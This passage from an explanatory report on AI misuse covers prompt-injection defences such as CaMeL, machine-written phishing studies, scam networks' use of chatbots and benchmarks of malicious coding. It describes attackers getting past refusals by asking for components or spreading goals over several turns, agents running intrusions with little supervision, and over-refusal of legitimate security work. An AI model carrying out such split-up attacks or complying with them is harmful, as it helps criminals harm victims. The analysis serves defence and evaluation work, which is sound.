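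Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to get past detection. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards. What the agent is allowed to do therefore affects the risk at least as much as the choice of model.

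### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The tool filter in the table does not need to recognise attacks. A model reads the user's task, selects the tools it requires, and removes the rest before the agent encounters outside text. An injected instruction to transfer money then fails because the agent no longer has a tool for transferring it. The filter gives no protection when the user's task and the attack need the same tool, so an agent that has to send an email for the user could also send one for the attacker.

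CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, restricts the agent's plan as well as its tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how it works. Applied to the hiring tool, the steps would be:

1. A *privileged* model receives only the recruiter's request and writes a short program: read the CV, score it, and book an interview if the score is high enough.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no say in the plan, reads the CV and returns the score and the candidate's email address.
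3. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

A hidden line in the CV cannot add a step, because the plan was fixed before any model read the CV. It can still change a value that the plan uses, such as the address for the invitation. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call under a written policy. A policy might forbid sending confidential interview notes to an address that came from the CV.

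Even this design leaves the hiring tool's original problem unsolved, because designs of this kind protect actions much better than answers. If the hidden line persuades the quarantined model to return a high score, the program will book the interview as planned. A policy could require a person to approve any booking based on a CV, but the recruiter would then lose much of the benefit of the tool. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest designs of this kind do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

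Results on AgentDojo favour such designs. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is substantially more secure on this benchmark than tool filtering, marking untrusted text or repeating the request, with a fairly modest loss of utility. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a related design, CoDA, against attackers who adapt to the defence, and reports an attack success rate of 0% however many attempts they made. The result assumes "oracle" policies, which specify correctly in advance what each task may do. It therefore shows how well enforcement works with the right rules, but not how a developer would write those rules for unforeseen requests.

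*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. It adapted CaMeL and another privilege control, Progent, to command-line agents and tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the margin of error on the attack success rate overlapped with that of the undefended agent. Progent also reduced utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models tested for utility. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. One possible explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it can also carry out most attacks.

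Fixing the plan in advance is also a drawback when outside text contains instructions that the user wants followed. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install software expects it to follow the installation guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes such helpful third-party instructions. An agent that ignores every instruction in a document would be safe on these tasks but fail to complete them.

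Training can make a model harder to inject. In the *INFUSE* tests, the only added defence that measurably improved security was a model Meta had trained to resist injection. Anthropic reported that, among its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing. Training doesn't require a policy for each task, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

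Chrome combines several of these approaches. Besides the critic, it runs a classifier on every page the agent reads and restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. It also tries to get the user's confirmation before the agent makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. The user knows better than any filter what the request meant, but can catch a bad action only if the confirmation shows what the agent is about to do.

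## Phishing and scams

In phishing, the user is the attacker and the victim is outside the conversation, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is honest and often the victim. The phishing user asks for a message, the model writes it, and the victim, who may never have used the application, later reads it and gives up a password or money. A check on the request and response covers only the first two steps.

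Whether a phishing email does harm depends on where its link leads. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Language models had written most of the emails, and 498 people clicked the link. It opened a page about recognising phishing, so nobody lost anything. A thief could have sent the same text with a different link and stolen passwords.

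The attacker can also add the link after the model writes the email, so the most dangerous part may be missing when a filter checks the response. In the notation used earlier, the link and the recipient are part of z, the outside facts that determine whether the exchange is safe.

### A threat model from 2023

*From Chatbots to PhishBots* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) divides phishing into several tasks. The attacker asks a commercial chatbot for an email that imitates a well-known organisation, and for a matching website that collects whatever the victim types. The attacker then puts the site online and sends the email with a link to it. The chatbot does only the writing and coding, but this saves time and lets people with little technical skill attempt the attack.

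In one study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude and Bard all refused open requests for a phishing attack. When asked for the parts of an attack in ordinary terms, the models produced working phishing sites and convincing emails without a jailbreak. Google gave the reported weakness its highest severity rating. Providers have since replaced all four models, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would comply.

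The study also produced a dataset of 1,255 requests for phishing websites and 2,109 for phishing emails. To create the email requests, the researchers gave GPT-4 real phishing emails and had it write requests that would produce them. They made 2,109 harmless requests in the same way from the archived office email of Enron, an American energy company. They then trained a small language model to recognise phishing requests before the chatbot answered.

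| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One website request | 94% |
| A website request together with the earlier ones | 96% |
| One email request | 94% |

On email requests, the classifier had a recall of 93% and a precision of 95%. Since the test set was balanced, these figures also give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision = 0.93 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 4.9%

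About one harmless email request in 20 would therefore be blocked, which is too many for an application that people use to draft emails all day. The test was probably also easier than real use. Phishing emails and Enron's office emails differ in topic as well as intent, so the classifier could do well by topic alone. An archive of office email is unlikely to contain many of the hard cases, such as a bank drafting a genuine security notice or a trainer drafting a sample phishing email.

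Saha Roy and colleagues also tested their classifier on accumulated requests, because a single request may look benign when the whole conversation is not. But the classifier does not take the response as input, so it has the limits of any request-only rule.

### How people respond to machine-written phishing

Saha Roy and colleagues did not send their emails to anyone. Other researchers have, and usually measure the *click rate*, the share of recipients who follow the link. It is one factor in a longer product:

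victims = emails sent × share delivered × share who click × share who then give something up

A language model can increase the first factor by making emails cheap to produce and the third by making them convincing. These experiments end when the recipient clicks, so they don't measure the last factor.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with 112 participants. Emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of 30–44%, compared with 19–28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69–79% for emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules.

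Two years later, the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each email to its recipient. The researchers' tool searched the web for each of 101 participants, compiled a profile and wrote the email, mainly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The click rate was 54% for both the fully automated emails and those written by human experts, 56% for automated emails with some human help, and 12% for ordinary phishing.

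The gap between personalised and ordinary emails is too large to be chance, but the tie with human experts is weak evidence of equal skill. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 25 people, so the margin of error around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 73%. The participants had also signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and had given their university and field in advance, so strangers would probably click less often.

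The university experiment is much larger and closer to a real attack. Czybik and colleagues started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Small models running on the researchers' own hardware turned this information into profiles and wrote an email to each of 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write the email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

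| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | Public information found | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | Public information found | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic | Public information found | 547 | 32 (5.9%) |
| Generic | No public information found | 3,106 | 112 (3.6%) |

The paper's figure for the first row is 10.0%, because it divides by emails sent rather than delivered. Its headline finding is that personalisation by models almost tripled the click rate, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both comparisons include people about whom the researchers had found nothing, and these people clicked less often even on the same generic emails. Among people with public information, the increase was

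10.4% ÷ 5.9% ≈ 1.8 times,

with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 2.5. Personalisation still clearly worked, but less well than the headline suggests. Some of the remaining difference may come from the subject matter. The generic emails were a password reset, which resembled earlier training exercises, and a staff survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations.

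More information about a person did not make the models' emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personalised emails, hardly more than the 5.5% for generic ones, while those with the shortest profiles clicked on 12.7%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the telling details. But they measured only small differences in wording, so the explanation may simply be that people with a large public presence receive more unsolicited invitations and trust them less.

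The researcher's emails were more than twice as effective as the models', but each click took about 29 minutes of skilled work. The automated emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. An attacker targeting one particular person would still do better to write by hand, but one who could use any employee's password would choose the models.

The university's warning to staff a week earlier, its regular training, and the use of models with at most 14 billion parameters probably kept the click rates down. Neither experiment on personalised phishing used a current model, so both may understate what an attacker could now achieve. Click rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with generic machine-written emails and 36,699 recipients that found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

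Ratings of phishing emails show the same pattern as clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found machine-written, personalised emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. Emails that seemed more personal also tended to seem less suspicious (rank correlation −0.49). The comparison with real emails probably favours the machine-written ones, because the archive contains only phishing emails that someone recognised.

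The content of the successful emails matters as much to a defender as the click rate. An invitation to a seminar contains no threat, false alarm about a bank account or request for a password. The university's commercial mail filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it.

### What scam networks ask for

OpenAI's case studies of the accounts it bans show criminals making similarly ordinary requests. In October 2025, the company described scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. One network pasted in messages from its targets and asked for replies in the voice of an invented investment expert. Another filled a group chat with half a dozen fake investors discussing their trades, and had the whole conversation translated from Chinese in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar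 also used the model to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

The same report describes equally bland phishing by suspected spies, whose Chinese-language accounts targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. The users typically asked for a short, formal email from an academic or a conference organiser, then adjusted the tone or regional vocabulary. Evidence outside the text exposed at least one of them, since someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages.

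OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams in more detail. "Date Bait" was a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. Its advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a receptionist. Human operators then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks". "False Witness" offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and American officials, and mostly used the model to translate messages to and from their targets.

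A translated message to a client or a warm reply to a stranger would be safe in most conversations. OpenAI places such requests and outputs in a "gray zone", where only the context distinguishes abuse from ordinary work. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges.

Some requests were more obviously fraudulent. One user in the Date Bait network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice, and others had the model write daily reports on how much to extract from each victim. The False Witness scammers generated fake membership cards for a bar association. A check on a single exchange could have caught some of these requests. Such obvious cases may be unusually common in published reports, because networks that avoid these mistakes are less likely to be caught and written about.

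The cases are weaker evidence about damage. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that Date Bait may have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and taken thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify this. Banning accounts has not ended such scams. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned more accounts, this time over romance, investment and fake police scams run from Poipet, Cambodia.

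### Using the same model to spot scams

People also paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they are genuine. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them.

The estimate seems to come from Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI threat investigator. In *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, an OpenAI newsletter from the previous month, Stubbs said "scam checks" account for about 15 million messages a month and estimated that three people protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Event Recap*, which summarises a talk by Stubbs, compares interactions instead of people and omits the words "up to". None of these accounts explains how OpenAI identified either kind of use.

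OpenAI's ratio of scam checks to scam use is hard to interpret. OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, so every unrecognised translation for a scammer makes the ratio look better than it is. The two uses also differ in effect, since one scam script can reach thousands of people while a scam check usually protects one. The claim that many people check messages this way is more credible than the ratio.

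The 15 million messages resemble exchange C, in which a user asks for an analysis of a scam email. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of these messages would interrupt 750,000 of them a month.

### What each defender can know

A user might ask a model for a short, polite email inviting a named researcher to speak at a conference. A defender who judges only the request learns the user's stated purpose, which is enough to stop someone who openly asks for a fake bank alert but doesn't show whether the conference exists. A defender who judges only the resulting email can see that it doesn't impersonate a company or press the reader for a password. Judging both together adds nothing here, because the request and the email are consistent with each other and with an honest organiser. A pair-level check is therefore most useful for recognisable scams and the benign-sensitive requests that resemble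 them, and much less useful for the personalised emails that worked best in the university experiment.

The recipient's mail service never receives the request, but it can check the sender's address and where the link leads. Language models may help it judge emails. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it detected 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false positives. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. However, the sample is small, and a mail service that handles millions of messages would need an extremely low false positive rate.

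A provider that acts on accounts can use evidence that no single exchange contains. It can notice one person writing as several lawyers, or match a registration address to a phishing report from another company. OpenAI and Meta have exchanged this kind of information. But the evidence takes time to accumulate, so some victims may already have paid before the provider acts. Banned scammers often try to start again, and the provider cannot see what they do with another company's model.

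All these measures except the mail service's depend on a provider that runs the model and can see the exchange. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids such a provider by running open models privately. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same situation. Someone who holds a model's weights can switch off any external filter and retrain the model to remove its refusals or an ordinary watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text). The paper proposes letting the model write the phishing email but marking it so that others can detect it later.

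Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to add a hidden *tag* whenever it writes phishing content. In simplified form, the training looks for new weights θ* that

minimise the error on tagged phishing examples,

subject to

error on ordinary text ≤ original error + ε₁
distance between θ* and the original weights ≤ ε₂
average difference between old and new outputs ≤ ε₃.

The three limits keep the model useful and make the change hard to notice. An attacker who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to remove it. Pang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, including after jailbreaks and further training by a simulated attacker. In their abstract they report a detection accuracy above 90% in every scenario, but in their introduction they give 85% for the less visible kind of tag. Looking for a tag took about 1% as long as comparable detection methods,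 which matters for a service that scans every email.

A tag shows that a particular model wrote the text and treated the task as phishing. It doesn't identify the sender, and it would also appear in emails written for a training exercise, so a company running one would have to exempt those emails from its filter. The model adds a tag only if it recognises the task as phishing, so it would leave the conference invitation untagged if it classified it as an ordinary invitation. The method also covers only models whose developers choose to install it, which excludes the untagged models people have already downloaded.

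Czybik and colleagues expect some of these emails to get past every filter and some recipients to click. They consider limiting the damage the most reliable protection, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login so that a stolen password is not enough.

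## Malicious code and cyber operations

A phishing email has to address its victim, so the text usually gives some sign of its purpose, but code often gives none. For example, a backup tool that protects files from thieves may use the same encryption function as ransomware that locks owners out of their files. Ransomware is a crime because of who runs it, on whose computer, and who keeps the key, and none of these facts has to appear in the code.

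Defenders and attackers also make the same requests. An administrator may want a script that lists a network's exposed services to find forgotten machines, and an intruder may want the same script to find a way in. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that many requests used to test models have equally plausible safe and unsafe readings. In the phishing-course example, the list of warning signs and the usable scam were different responses, but here the same script would serve both the administrator and the intruder, so reading the request and response together may add little.

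Asking for code one function at a time is good programming practice, so it doesn't look odd the way asking for a scam email one sentence at a time would. The purpose of a piece of code may also depend on the program it joins, and that program may be on the user's own computer, where no filter can read it.

Sometimes the user is honest and only the code is harmful. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes Scam2Prompt, a project in which a language model wrote 1,559 innocent-looking requests in the style of ordinary developers. Other models responded with code containing links to scam websites. Across a wider set of models, 12.7% to 43.8% of responses contained such links. Those rates overstate the everyday risk because the project's researchers kept only requests that had already produced bad links from four models. Neither the request nor the code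 looks suspicious in these cases, and the researchers identified the harm by looking up the addresses in databases of malicious sites.

### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval is a group of tests that Meta began publishing in December 2023 and has since extended three times. The tests answer different questions, so "the CyberSecEval score" means little unless the writer names the test. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a 2026 adaptation in a public collection of AI tests, includes these three:

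| Test | Material | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Help with attacks | 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks | Whether the response gives useful help, as judged by language models |
| False refusals | 750 harmless requests that sound suspicious | Whether the response contains the wording of a refusal |
| Insecure code | 1,916 ordinary programming tasks, in two formats | Whether a scanner finds known types of flaw in the code |

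The first test draws its categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary. The third measures how often a model gives an honest programmer code that an attacker could later exploit. Young and Moody complain that writers often confuse this with the refusal of malicious requests. Meta also includes tests of prompt injection, persuasion in phishing conversations, misuse of tools that run code, and the automatic repair of flaws.

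Bhatt and colleagues added the second test in 2024 because training a model to refuse attacks can also make it refuse legitimate security work. Their *false refusal rate* corresponds to a filter's false positive rate. In their experiments, many models answered most of the borderline requests while refusing most requests for help with attacks.

Both tests fix the user's purpose in advance, which a defender cannot do in a live product. A model's good results on both sets therefore do not show that anyone could sort real traffic by the user's purpose.

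Inspect Evals ran a trial in April 2026 with 23 of the 1,000 attack requests. GPT-5.4 refused none of them and gave harmful help on eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused ten and also gave harmful help on eight. The margin of error for eight out of 23 is about 16% to 57%, so the trial can't rank the models, and Inspect Evals presents it as a check that the software works. The trial does illustrate why refusal rates are a poor measure of harm, since a model can answer a dangerous-sounding request harmlessly, and one that refuses often can still give harmful help on the requests it answers.

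Refusal rates from different collections are even harder to compare. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious coding requests, which ranged from 100 to 12,662 items and defined malware differently. None reported a standard measure of how much labellers agreed on what counted as a refusal. Refusal rates also vary with the form of the request. In RMCBench, one of the 13, models refused 40.4% of malicious requests written in words but only 11.5% of those that supplied existing code to work on.

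### Malicious goals spread over several turns

Most of these collections use single requests. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, tested what happens when a user spreads a malicious coding goal over a conversation. They started with 13 kinds of malware and 387 short phrases describing malicious aims. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned these into three types of test material:

- 1,821 plain malicious requests
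- 5,430 single requests reworded with known jailbreak methods
- 3,601 conversations that divided a goal into at most five smaller tasks

Each turn in a conversation has a label from "benign" to "malicious" that describes everything the user has asked for so far, so the same message can have different labels in different conversations. Two held-out test sets contain 200 items each, all confirmed by hand to have a malicious aim. The second covers a kind of malware left out of the training data, to test whether a model can recognise something new.

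The tests covered 20 models, seven closed and 13 open. Averaged over the two test sets, refusal rates ranged from 13.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 54.5% for Amazon Nova Pro among the closed models, and from 2.5% for StableCode-3B to 49.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B among the open ones. Most models refused the plain requests fairly well, but spreading the goal over several turns lowered refusal rates below those for reworded single requests, by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

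The researchers also trained nine open models on MoCHA's other 10,084 examples, mixed with ordinary programming tasks. The average refusal rate rose from about 22% to 48%. The largest of the nine improved even on the kind of malware it had not seen in training:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, mixed test set | 60.0% | 88.5% |
| Refusals, kind of malware left out of training | 38.0% | 71.0% |
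| Ordinary programming tasks solved | 80.1% | 79.3% |

The programming tasks in the last row are general exercises, so they would not show whether the trained model had started to refuse legitimate security work. In one of the paper's examples, a user claims to be a security researcher and asks for a demonstration script. The original model writes it, but the trained model refuses. A real researcher who sent the same words would presumably get the same refusal.

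A refusal rate also doesn't measure when a model refuses. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues want a model to help while a conversation is harmless and stop once it becomes clearly malicious, but a model that refused everything from the first message would get a perfect score. The harm window was meant to solve this problem for conversation monitors.

The conversations were written in advance, so the simulated user could not react to answers as a real attacker would. Nobody ran the resulting code, and some of it may not have worked. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The large drops are good evidence that those models judged each message too much in isolation, but they don't show how much usable malware an attacker would have obtained.

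### Building blocks in a real case

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, that were used to try to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused direct requests for malicious programs. The operator, who seems to have run several accounts, then asked mostly for components and probably assembled them elsewhere.

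OpenAI calls some of these outputs "not inherently malicious" unless someone misuses them outside its service. That is plausible for many components, such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser, which could be part of a password manager's import feature or a program that steals passwords. However, OpenAI's list also includes methods of hiding programs from security software, which have far fewer innocent uses. A check that carefully examined each request together with its response might have stopped some of these exchanges, though a security tester could also have had a good reason for them.

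OpenAI identified the group partly from evidence outside any single exchange. The operator kept returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested continuing development rather than occasional curiosity. The people behind the accounts also posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel used by criminals. Without that channel, OpenAI would have had a weaker case for linking the accounts to a criminal group.

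The case is poor evidence of how much damage the model caused. OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service, and found no sign that the model gave the group abilities the group couldn't have got from public sources. The model may still have saved the group time, which this comparison does not measure.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

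The 832 accounts are some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used. This probably favours heavy users, since someone caught after two questions would leave little to classify. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, featured in 80% of the cases.

The study's most quoted figure is 67.3%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary, describes it as the share of accounts that used AI to prepare for attacks, "such as writing malware". The full study is more exact:

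560 accounts with malware development ÷ 832 accounts = 67.3%

The broader category of developing attack capabilities covers 574 accounts, or 69%. The 67.3% figure is the share of accounts in a selected sample that used Claude for malware development at least once. It is not a share of requests, of all banned accounts or of all cyberattacks, and it doesn't show that the malware worked or that anyone used it.

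Far fewer accounts, 54 (6.5%), used the model for *lateral movement*, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the victim's network. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

Guru and colleagues devised this score themselves. Traditional formulas multiply their factors, so a zero anywhere makes the risk zero. Theirs adds them:

traditional risk = threat × vulnerability × impact
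Anthropic's score = actor's threat profile + model's contribution + actual or potential impact

An inexperienced user might accidentally produce a working attack tool. The user has no bad intent, so multiplying the scores would give a risk of zero even though the tool is dangerous. Adding them gives a risk above zero, both in this case and when someone clearly wants to attack but has no known victim. The result measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

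The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The sample is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in which accounts Anthropic caught is much harder to rule out. If investigators became better at finding serious operations, the share would rise even if attackers had not changed, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

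The two publications also differ on what changed. Anthropic writes in the summary that attackers shifted from getting into systems to working inside them. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and report that the most common techniques stayed much the same all year. The score may have captured a real change within these techniques, but the evidence that attackers became more dangerous is less clear than the jump from 33% to 56% suggests.

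### When the response is an action

The account with the highest score, 100, belonged to an espionage group that Anthropic stopped in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but no more than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to how the group connected the steps. Claude Code ran commands, interpreted the results and chose what to do next, with people intervening at only a few important points. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination.

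Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes more operations of this type from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. The degree of independence varied:

| Role of the model | Role of the people |
|---|---|
| Helps to write malware or phishing tools | Run the attack themselves |
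| Runs commands and collects data in victims' networks | Choose each target |
| Works against several victims for hours or days | Give little input or supervision |
| Runs scheduled collection jobs | Take no part while the job runs |

In one theft linked to the ShinyHunters criminal group, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud system in roughly three hours, so a provider that needed a day to review an account would have been far too late to stop them.

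People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Anthropic also notes that greater AI independence does not always mean greater harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious attacks. CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, is a fair summary of these cases. They show what some attackers can do, but Anthropic chose them as the most notable and warns that they are not typical, so they do not show how many attackers work this way.

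Such an operation no longer fits into one request and one response. If x is the user's request, a an action, r its result and y the final message, the exchange becomes

x → a₁ → r₁ → a₂ → r₂ → … → y.

A text filter that reads only the request and the response might receive just an instruction to assess some systems, followed by a short report that the work is finished. Reading each of the model's actions separately is better but may still not be enough, because logging in to a server, listing its users and copying a database are all normal parts of an administrator's job. The defender has to judge the sequence and know who owns the server.

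Agents make the defender's job easier in one respect. An agent usually sends the result of each action back to the model before choosing the next, so the company running the model receives much more evidence than it would from someone who only asked for a script. It might be able to recognise a stolen database in the results, for example. But the evidence is hard to put together. One Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report had a lead agent divide the work among many others running in parallel, and saved its targets and stolen credentials between sessions, so each agent's context contained only part of the operation.

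Models may also be less cautious when they work as agents. Young and Moody cite results from JAWS-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents, in which attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked as an agent as when it only answered requests. The tests covered seven models from 2025, so the ratio may not apply to current ones.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block requests for clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware. The company is also developing signals to detect long sequences of independent actions. It has not published detection rates for these signals with the study, so their value is still unclear.

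### Access by identity

Even a complete record of the actions taken on a system may not show whether its owner agreed to them. A provider can instead check who the user is before offering the most sensitive help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this approach for two versions of the same underlying model, released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

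Anthropic had already split an earlier model this way, giving a small group of cyberdefenders a version with safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) sets out three levels of access for approved security teams, who face fewer automatic blocks than ordinary users.

In the earlier notation, the user's identity is part of z, the outside facts that a rule h(x, y) does not receive. A provider that checks users' organisations can answer a security company and refuse an unverified user, even if both send the same request and would receive the same code.

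To see what verifying users can achieve, suppose 1,000 people send an identical request, 700 of them honest and 300 attackers. The provider has verified 500 of the honest users, and five of the attackers have obtained verified accounts.

| Policy | Attackers helped | Honest users refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Answer only verified users | 5 | 200 | 205 |

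The text is the same for everyone here, so any rule based on the text alone would make at least 300 errors. Verification reduces the total to 205 and stops nearly all the attackers, but almost all the remaining errors are refusals of legitimate users whom the provider has not verified. The policy's success therefore depends on both how many legitimate users and how few attackers can get approval.

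Anthropic's September report gives good reason to expect some attackers to get through. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys (the credentials that software uses to call a model), so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. If a verified company lost such a key, the evidence about identity would wrongly suggest that the attacker's requests came from that company. A criminal group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including through companies in the AI supply chain, but every attempt failed.

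A person can also be both a researcher and a criminal. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A provider that accepted such rewards as proof of good character might have approved this person, so providers still need to watch what users do after approving them.

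Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the identity checks in particular, because Fable is open to everyone and relies on its safeguards, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

The main drawback of the safeguards on the general models is that they hinder honest users. Anthropic describes these safeguards as conservative and says they block most cyber work. It is still trying to reduce false positives in secure coding, so the blocks affect programmers who only want to protect their own software.

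Approved teams avoid many of these blocks, but they must first apply and show that their work qualifies. A security company with clients and a legal department can probably do this easily. It may be much harder for a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or an independent researcher who has found a flaw and needs to understand it quickly. The programme is also of little use to someone who can't reveal a client's name or an unfinished investigation to the provider.

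Better safeguards can reduce the number of people who need approval. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the security news site Help Net Security, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If both claims hold for similar traffic, more than half of the requests that the previous model blocked were probably safe to answer. Measuring how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes would require a false refusal test on real security work, checked by people who know the purpose of each request.

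## Harmful content and the transformation of existing text

A threat or a racial slur can hurt whoever reads it, so people can often recognise hate, harassment and sexual content from the text alone. Malicious code and dangerous instructions cause harm only when someone runs or follows them. Moderation systems usually apply one set of labels to all of this material, and their designers disagree about whether to label the request, the response or the pair.

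### What the labels measure

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a moderation model from Meta and the definitions it applies. Its category for violence and hate covers slurs and statements that advocate discrimination, encourage violence or could help people plan violence. The category for sexual content covers explicit text and encouragement of particular sex acts. The categories for weapons, drugs and other crimes cover text that encourages an offence or could help someone commit it, including instructions.

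Under these definitions, a text can be harmful because of what it expresses, as with a slur, or because of what it enables, as with neutrally worded instructions for a weapon. This difference matters when someone asks a model to process an existing text, because quoting a slur to report it changes what the speaker expresses, while quoting instructions leaves them just as usable.

In the self-harm category, Inan and colleagues count any response without links to health resources as inappropriate if the user has implied an intention to harm themselves, even if the response is entirely supportive. A moderator can't apply this rule without reading the request.

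### Labelling the request, the response or the pair

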